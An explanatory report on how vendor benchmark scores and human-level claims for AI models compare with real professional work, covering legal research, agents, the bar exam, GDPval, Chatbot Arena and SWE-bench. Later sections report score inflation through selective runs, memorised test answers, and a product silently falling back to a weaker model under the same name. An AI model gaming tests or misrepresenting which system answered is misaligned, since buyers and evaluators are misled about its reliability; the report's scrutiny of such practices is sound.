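LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because the products have changed since 2024. A later test, *VLAIR*, published by the evaluation company Vals AI in October 2025, had better results. Law firms supplied 200 questions of the kind they meet in practice, and lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which product had written them. Three specialized tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialized tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources.

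The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. These scores also covered sources and presentation. Strong performance did carry over to realistic questions here, but the result is limited because the products got a hint about which jurisdiction to search and no one could ask a follow-up question. Average scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

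The evaluators gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the answers contained hallucinations, and it can't be used to measure how far error rates have fallen since the earlier study. The score also doesn't cover Lexis+ AI or Westlaw. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vendors with poor results have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole.

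### Research tasks that take hours

A legal research tool answers one question at a time. Vendors also sell agents that work through long tasks by themselves, and here a score on short problems says even less about the finished work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how well coding agents do with research tasks inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often they finished without human intervention:

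| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. It also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and deliver their output to users, so a customer can't infer much from either rate about a different kind of work.

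These estimates come from work that OpenAI wanted done, which makes them more realistic than most benchmarks. But OpenAI is evaluating its own products, and its researchers probably know better than most customers how to instruct an agent and which jobs to give it. Its previous report, from September, also left uncertain outcomes out of the success charts, according to The Rundown AI. If 50 tasks succeed, 50 fail and 25 are unclear, the success rate is 50% when the unclear ones are left out and 40% when they are counted as failures.

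### How errors compound, and why recovery matters

Long tasks are hard partly because a single mistake can spoil them. Suppose a task has a number of steps, every step has to be right, and the chance of getting each one right is the same and doesn't depend on the others. The chance of finishing without an error is then the chance for one step multiplied by itself once for every step:

chance of success = (chance of a correct step)^(number of steps)

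With 99% per step and 100 steps, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Chance of a correct step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time on short questions could thus fail most 100-step tasks. Raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a minor gain on a benchmark, but it increases the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

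The formula assumes that no error can be undone, but an agent can often notice a mistake and fix it. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten before they do any damage, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. This raises its chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. If it corrects only half of its errors, the chance is 61%.

An agent's ability to recover from a mistake depends on whether there is a sign that something has gone wrong. A program crash is a clear sign, but an agent that misreads a court ruling may get none, and everything it writes afterward may rest on the misreading. An agent can also make things worse by "correcting" something that was right. In two of the 30 medical conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the model began with a correct response and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details.

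In OpenAI's figures, agents completed more of the longer tasks than the simple formula predicts. If a task that takes twice as long has twice as many steps, its success rate should be the square of the rate for the shorter task. For October, that would be 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, but the agents completed 35%. For March, the formula gives 5%, but the actual rate was 13%.

Recovery from errors could explain why success rates fall less than expected on longer tasks, but so could differences in difficulty between tasks. If half of the shorter tasks have a success rate of 79% and the other half 25%, the average is 52%. Doubling the number of steps would lower these rates to 62% and 6%, for an average of 34%, whereas squaring the overall average would give only 27%. The easier tasks keep the average higher without any agent correcting an error. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that long tasks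 are hopeless by treating a benchmark score as the chance of success at each step, or to assume that the score applies unchanged to a whole day's work.

### What people add, and how strict the work is

Human help had a very different effect at OpenAI than in the medical trial. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* cites the company's September report, in which more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention. People and agents together therefore completed more than twice as many of these tasks as the agents did without help. Buyers with skilled staff to supervise an agent can get a higher success rate than the agent achieves alone, but the time those staff spend reduces the savings. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents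 ace 79% of training-run checks*).

The difference may arise because OpenAI's researchers are experts and the trial's participants were not, but expertise isn't always enough. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who used a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another study they cite, radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and again the AI alone did better. Software may be easier to supervise because people can run it to see whether it works, while a doctor who disagrees with a model often has no quick way to find out which of them is right.

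Real use sometimes matched the test in the medical trial. In four of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, people using the model chose the right course of action at least as often as the model answered the related exam questions correctly. Three of the four involved Command R+. People who used Llama 3 also chose the right course of action about as often as Llama 3 did alone, with no statistically significant difference. But Llama 3 was the weakest of the three models on that task, so its users had a lower score to match.

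Work can also require more than a test does. A benchmark usually averages over many answers, so one bad answer barely lowers the score, but a lawyer who files a brief with one invented case may be fined. The Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI lists fines of $10,000 for a lawyer in California, $5,000 for one in New York and $1,000 for one in Florida after they relied on material that ChatGPT had made up. According to Vals AI, there were more than 370 reported court submissions worldwide with AI-invented citations or incorrect legal analysis by October 2025.

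If any error is unacceptable, someone has to check everything, and the checking can use up the time the tool saves. Magesh and colleagues write that lawyers must either verify every statement and citation, which undercuts the promised efficiency, or neglect their professional duties. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one AI product without developing definite measures of its benefit. Checking the output took so much work that the firm found any gain in efficiency hard to measure.

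## What does a claim of human-level performance rest on?

A buyer who believes that a model works as well as a professional has less reason to check its output. Whether that belief is right depends on which people the vendor compared the model with, what the task and conditions were, who graded the work, and whether average or worst performance counts. Human baselines can differ greatly. ConfidenceBench used one volunteer with a minute per question, while the lawyers in Vals AI's study could use any research tool except generative AI.

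Exams written for people test a small sample of skills. This works because people who have those skills usually have related ones too, but models don't follow the same pattern. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* puts GPT-4 between the 45th and 66th percentiles on the AMC 12, a US high school math contest, but between the 6th and 12th on the AMC 10, an easier contest for younger students. OpenAI had to extrapolate these percentiles, so they are rough, but few students would do so much better on the harder contest.

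### How 298 points became "the top 10%"

OpenAI's most famous claim of human-level performance was that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, is scored out of 400 points. Half come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from a written section with six essays and a two-part practical exercise. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

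A percentile ranks a score against those of a group of test takers. The organization that writes the bar exam doesn't publish percentiles for it, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure, though it did for other exams. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to trace GPT-4's reported percentile to its source. Researchers at the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX center had run the simulated exam. In a footnote to a draft paper, they wrote that GPT-4 approached the 90th percentile on a chart "generally available online". The most prominent such charts came from Illinois, which used to publish percentiles for a similar exam. Its February 2019 chart put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

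States hold the exam in February and July. Most people who take it in February have already failed in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers. In Illinois, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking probably came from the February chart, which would mean it was compared mainly with people who had failed before. On the latest July chart, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

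About 23% of July test takers are repeating the exam, so Martínez made a separate estimate for first-timers, whose average score is about 287.6. Martínez assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, used New York's pass rate to work out how widely they spread, and put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile of first-timers.

People who fail the bar exam don't become lawyers, so a comparison with lawyers has to leave them out. If 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4's 298 and the average is 287.6, a rough calculation gives a standard deviation of about 34 points, with about 30% scoring below 270 and failing. The other 32% who score below GPT-4 are 46% of the 70% who pass, so GPT-4 would rank slightly below the middle of that group. Martínez's results give the 45th percentile, although the abstract gives the 48th.

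| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last figure for written work is probably too low, because Martínez left out everyone who scored below 135 on the written section, half of the total needed to pass. But someone with 130 points for written work and 145 for multiple choice passes with 275. The comparison therefore excludes some people who became lawyers despite writing weaker answers than GPT-4.

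All four rows describe the same answers by the same model. "The top 10% of test takers" may be accurate for one group, but few readers would guess that most people in that group had already failed the exam. GPT-4 still improved on GPT-3.5, which Martínez estimated was at about the 2nd percentile among first-time test takers. That puts the gain at about 60 percentile points instead of the 80 that OpenAI reported.

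### What the graders and the prompt contributed

Official graders of the written work follow a detailed rubric for each question and train together by marking the same 30 essays without knowing who wrote them. The Casetext and Stanford researchers instead compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland, and Martínez points out that nobody knows what scores those samples received. The researchers at first knew whose work they were grading. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, who awarded the same marks or higher. This somewhat eases the concern about bias, but there is no sign that these lawyers had the official rubric or training either.

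A small grading error would change the percentile a lot. If GPT-4 deserved nine fewer points for its written work, its rank on the written half would drop from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July test takers. The researchers acknowledged that such grading varies, but said their assessment was unlikely to be wrong enough to change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed. GPT-4 had 28 points to spare, so this is a good defense of the claim that it passed, but not of the claim that it outscored nine out of ten people.

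When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test across 50 runs, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, almost exactly the original 75.7%. But the prompt made a large difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when it was only asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when it was given detailed instructions and worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores would be at the 48th and 82nd percentiles for multiple choice. Someone who simply types in a legal question is closer to the first case.

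*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of training models on bar exam questions, cites the lower 68th and 45th percentiles as corrections to OpenAI's figure but does not recalculate them.

Even an undisputed percentile would be limited evidence of GPT-4's ability to do legal work. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and multiple-choice questions don't resemble what lawyers do. Human candidates also take it without books, while GPT-4 was trained on a vast amount of text.

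### "Human performance" and "Ph.D. level"

OpenAI's later slogans are less specific than a percentile. In July 2025 the company said ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out computer tasks, surpassed human performance on data science tasks by a "significant margin". The following month it presented GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI quotes both claims.

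The first claim depends on who the humans were. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a study in which the data company Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, to do four tasks from the monthly closing of a company's books. Their average score was about 37%, but the best attempts reached about 90%. GPT-5 scored about 69%, so a claim that it beat the average accountant by a significant margin would be true, even though it was far behind the best human attempts. Likewise, a company with strong data scientists can't tell from OpenAI's wording whether ChatGPT agent would outperform them.

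"Ph.D. level" is harder to test, because a doctorate certifies that a person has completed original research in one field, not that they reached a certain score. A model that answers graduate-level science questions has shown some of the knowledge such research requires, but not the ability to choose a research question, notice that an experiment has failed or defend a conclusion. The slogan also advertises a team of experts, which implies this ability in many fields.

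### GDPval: comparing finished work

In September 2025, weeks after launching GPT-5, OpenAI published GDPval, a test much closer to paid work, in which experts compare a model's finished product with a professional's. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From these they chose the highest-earning occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital, with tasks weighted by importance and frequency. The 44 occupations they selected include software developers, sales managers and shipping clerks.

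Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

OpenAI used 220 of these tasks for its main comparison. Other experts in the same occupation were given the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model tried every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because style could reveal which model had produced the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

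The table shows how often graders rated a model's work as good as or better than the professional's. The first two figures come from Gizmodo, the third from Patwardhan and colleagues, and the rest from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026).

| | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
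| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

GPT-5 therefore lost to the professional in about 61% of comparisons around the time OpenAI was marketing it as a team of experts. This is evidence against any broad reading of the slogan, but it doesn't directly refute it, because the professionals weren't necessarily Ph.D.s. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 was winning or tying in more than five out of six comparisons.

Because ties count in the model's favor, a model that is only as good as the professionals can score above 50%. If 10% of comparisons were ties, for example, it would score 55%. GPT-5.5 is so far above that level that ties can't explain its whole lead unless they were very common, but OpenAI's combined figure for wins and ties doesn't show how many there were.

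Newer models don't always score higher on this kind of test. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own adaptation of GDPval and found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored about 45 Elo points lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo is a rating system from chess, and on its usual scale, the older model would be expected to win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have scored lower because it did less work.

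### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate counts every loss equally, whether the model's slides look untidy or its advice would injure a patient. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate how serious GPT-5's losses were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or worse, and about 3% were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23% of ratings, the expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

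GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, so roughly 18% of its work was unusable and 1.8%, or one piece in 55, was catastrophic. A professional's work on a task cost $361 on average, and GPT-5's cost less than a dollar. A customer who used GPT-5's output without checking it would therefore save about $360 per task. Even without counting the merely unusable work, that saving would disappear if the average catastrophic error cost more than about $20,000. An error in a medical diagnosis or a large contract could easily cost more.

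Having an expert check the model's work reduces the risk but also the savings. A review cost $86 on average. If an expert reviewed each piece and redid the 61% that fell short, the total would be about $307 per task, or 15% less than having the expert do everything. At GPT-5.5's win rate, with other costs unchanged, the total would be about $141, a saving of about 61%. These calculations assume that reviewers find every serious error. They also assume that the professional's own work is always acceptable, which favors people in the comparison.

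The claim also depends on the graders' opinions. Two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, and they judged style and layout as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original test largely because of its formatting and slide design, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude's win rate was 48% for PowerPoint files and only 14% for plain text. The plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so appearance may not explain the whole gap.

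Some researchers save money by using an AI judge instead of experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether a model's work on GDPval matched the professional's. In a comparison of three AI judges, each pair agreed on 72% to 77% of cases. The human experts were about as consistent, but agreement among AI judges doesn't show that a client would agree with them. A vendor that quotes a win rate should therefore say who or what judged the work.

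GDPval also leaves out much of what professionals do, including physical work, conversations with clients or colleagues, and work that uses private data or specialized company software. Each request includes the context the model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Claims about a single occupation are weaker still, because the 220 graded tasks include only five per occupation.

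OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) tested whether the scores predict what customers do, and found that business use of the company's strongest models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. But the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The GDPval gains would account for about 12% of the variation in growth, and with so few departments, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

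OpenAI made its broadest claim so far when it released GPT-6 Astra, announcing that the model likely marked the beginning of artificial general intelligence (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). The company defines this as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GDPval can't establish that a model meets this definition, because it excludes physical work and gives the model a complete brief. OpenAI's internal data from October is also hard to reconcile with the word "autonomous", since its agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

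The wording became more modest in November, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "professional outputs that match industry standards". To test this claim, a buyer would need to know which industry, which standard and how often the outputs match it.

### Claims that held up or proved too modest

Some human-level claims have strong evidence. In Mercor's accounting study, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most human attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Even the model's worst attempt beat the best human one, which is better evidence than an average. The model cost $0.21 for each requirement met, and the accountants cost $10.35.

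This evidence covers only four tasks. Mercor originally designed them to make models fail, so they contain hidden details, and overlooking one number could ruin a score. The people who wrote them expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. The participants couldn't ask colleagues for help and didn't know the company. Barton concludes that models now outperform junior accountants on well-defined tasks of medium length, but doesn't conclude that they can replace accountants. Twenty perfect attempts also can't rule out occasional failure. If the attempts were independent, a model that fails about 14% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on all 20.

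The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how well a system learns to handle unfamiliar environments, and its makers defined a human baseline for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The next-best result in OpenAI's comparison was 30.2%, from Claude Opus 5. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra, so the gap may partly reflect the setup, but the company says the changes weren't specific to this test. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels and had effectively reached human level on the test. A buyer can check the claim "human-level on ARC-AGI-3" because it specifies the task and the comparison.

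The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. They reached 94% by September, as Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On the hardest set of problems, GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% in April and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, although Astra's score is from a revised version.

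AI has also solved problems that no person had, and "Ph.D. level" would understate such results. An internal version of GPT-5.5 found a proof of a longstanding result about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some pattern is certain to appear. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* describes how, on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The theorem shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

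### Why checkable tasks support stronger claims

A proof avoids most of the problems with the bar exam score. Nobody has to choose a comparison group, because no mathematician had proved the result before. The grader's taste doesn't matter either, because a program called Lean can check each logical step. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the result about Ramsey numbers come with versions for Lean.

Whether answers can be checked also affects which measure of performance matters. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 5% of attempts. In 100 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. A program that recognizes correct solutions can discard the failures, so the user sees only the success. Without such a program, the user has 100 answers, about 95 of them wrong, and no easy way to find the correct ones. A claim about a model's best performance is therefore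 useful for proofs, but a patient or a client needs to know about its ordinary and worst performance.

A proof produced by an AI system can't support a general claim about the system's reliability. It shows that the system solved a problem at least once, but not how many attempts it took or how the system would do on a task that nobody can check. Even when software passes every test, the system that wrote it may have misunderstood what the customer wanted.

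A simple check can miss an omission in a correct answer, as in an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work. A client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't warn her that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through. A grader checking only the two dates would have marked the reply correct.

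There is a good case that this gap between checkable and open-ended work is closing fast. OpenAI's best published score on GDPval, whose tasks have no single right answer, more than doubled in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barton reports that 18 months before the accounting study, the best models performed worse than the average accountant. Experts can also turn part of an open-ended job into a checklist, as Mercor did, which makes progress easier to measure and gives developers something to train on. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI reports 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months later.

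The size of the remaining gap is harder to establish than the speed of progress. Artificial Analysis measured 69% for GPT-6 Astra on its own version of AutomationBench, far above OpenAI's 41.4%, so the setup can matter more than the model. The best model scores only 12% on *GDPx*, a benchmark of professional and scientific work from November 2026 (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), but a low score doesn't place a model below human level unless people have taken the same test. Professionals can also score far below 100%; Mercor's accountants averaged 37% on work from their own profession.

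## Who checks vendors' figures, and what do they find?

Vendors produce most of the scores in their own marketing, but research groups, companies and government institutes now test many of the same models. These testers usually get about the same score when they repeat a vendor's test, but a model can look much weaker on tests they choose. The developer of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro reported figures that placed it about level with American models released two months earlier. A US government institute ran its own tests and found it level with one that was eight months old.

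### How an honest score can flatter a model

A vendor measuring a score chooses the version of the model, the benchmark, the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. Each choice can raise the score without the vendor saying anything false. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmark results, warns that these choices make any two scores hard to compare. It found that the API provider, the company whose servers run the model, caused the largest swings in scores, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

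The wording of a prompt can affect test scores more than the choice of model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on three sets of math problems. The prompt came from the developer, Z.ai, and told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence, instructions that few customers would think to type. Without this prompt, scores were 5–10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On the same problems, the five models that CAISI compared scored less than five points apart.

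Luck also helps a vendor that reports only its best result. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. Its score varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The more often the vendor runs the test, the higher its best score is likely to be:

| Number of runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.8% |
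| 5 | 73.8% |
| 10 | 75.0% |
| 20 | 76.1% |

A vendor that reported the best of ten runs could truthfully say that its model had scored 75%, though a customer should expect 70%. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because a model gets many questions right every time and others wrong every time, so its scores vary less. Reporting the average avoids this inflation. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Averaging that many runs would cut the standard deviation of the reported score in this example to 0.8 points.

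A vendor can also let the model answer each question several times and submit the most common answer. If the model in the example answers each question five times and needs at least three right answers, its score rises from 70% to 84%. Customers could do the same, but they would pay for five answers to each question.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Vendors can choose which model to report as well as which run. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 vendors. They found that the site let a few vendors test several variants of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it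 released Llama 4, and Google tested ten.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of those variants, so they don't know how much Meta gained. To test whether the practice could help, they entered one of their own models twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

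The 17-point gap between the identical entries is within the margin of error of about 20 points either way. But a vendor can exploit an error of that size by picking the best of many entries. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points above their average by luck alone. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of direct contests, yet it can be worth several places in the ranking. The researchers' simulations are less helpful, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

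According to Singh and colleagues, the winning variant on the leaderboard was also not guaranteed to match the version available to customers.

Vendors whose models appear often on the site also collect more of its prompts and votes, which they can use for training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of this data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark whose prompts resemble the site's. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A vendor could therefore climb the leaderboard without making its model much better at other tasks.

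Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a vendor that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operator, LMArena (now called Arena), thanked them and promised improvements, but disputed some of their facts. One correction, which has no bearing on private testing, put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. Much of that disagreement may be about definitions. The paper estimates that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and that models with downloadable weights but less openness received 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, close to the operator's figure.

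### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also lose its value without any selective reporting. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the fault and the code from before a programmer fixed it. The model's fix must pass hidden tests.

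In February 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults in the benchmark, one that lowers scores and one that raises them.

Some tests reject correct work. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to other bugs that the description left out. These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

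The second fault is contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. The problems and their solutions are public, and many AI developers train models on the projects that the problems come from. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it got the option from memorized release notes for the software.

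OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini recited both when given only the problem's identification number. These examples show that the models had been trained on part of the test, but they don't show how many points each gained from it. A buyer comparing their scores therefore couldn't tell how much of a difference came from memory rather than skill.

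Independent testing doesn't solve this problem. The operators of SWE-bench ran the current models themselves in February 2026, which Willison (2026) welcomed in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. This prevents vendors from choosing the prompt and tools, but a model that has memorized a fix can use it no matter who runs the test. Replacing the benchmark is also difficult. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it and now estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

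### When outsiders repeat the tests

Vendors' individual scores closely matched independent results in the best available comparison. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs for eight models, one from each developer. The largest difference was 2.8 percentage points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and every difference was within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% according to Epoch AI. Six of the eight published scores were slightly higher than Epoch AI's, but the test's standard error of two to three points is too large to detect a small exaggeration. Meta's score on this fixed exam was about right, even though private testing gave the company an advantage on a leaderboard.

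Some gaps are larger. Anthropic reported 65% on the same exam for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to test settings, which vendors often don't publish in enough detail for anyone to find the cause.

Evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI (2026) chose nine benchmarks before seeing any results, tested the model on them, and judged it similar to the older GPT-5. The table shows some of CAISI's measurements.

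| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| PUMaC 2024 (math) | 96% | 95% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% |

The two models were almost equal in science and math, but DeepSeek's model trailed by 14 to 17 points on the last three tests, which the company's report didn't include. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so there is no sign that the company inflated it. The omissions don't prove that DeepSeek hid bad results either, since it had no access to PortBench. But a buyer who saw only the tests DeepSeek selected would have overestimated the model.

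CAISI chose to give five fields equal weight, so a buyer who cares only about math could reasonably prefer DeepSeek's comparison. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Fixing the benchmarks in advance protects against picking them for their results, but the set could still happen to favor one side.

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 had a similar outcome. Z.ai described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% to Opus 4.8's 60.7%, and CAISI found that even the older Opus 4.6 did significantly better than GLM-5.2. CAISI did reproduce Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a math exam, and agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest model with downloadable weights for coding.

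### What evaluators can see, and who pays them

Anyone with an account can send a model questions through its API. Epoch AI uses this access to rerun public benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis used it to run a new one, AA-Omniscience. Some checks need even less access. For example, Martínez reassessed GPT-4's bar exam percentile largely from published exam statistics. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, evaluators can run it on their own machines. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so neither company could alter its model during the test.

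Testing closed models requires more cooperation from vendors. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with some safeguards turned off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. The results show what the models can do, but customers get the versions with safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent groups without special access couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, and that even professionals couldn't readily tell whether a weaker model was answering under the same name. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the rate of fallback to the weaker model was 100%. The test of voting information also led to a dispute over which product the testers had reached and whether Claude behaves differently through the API.

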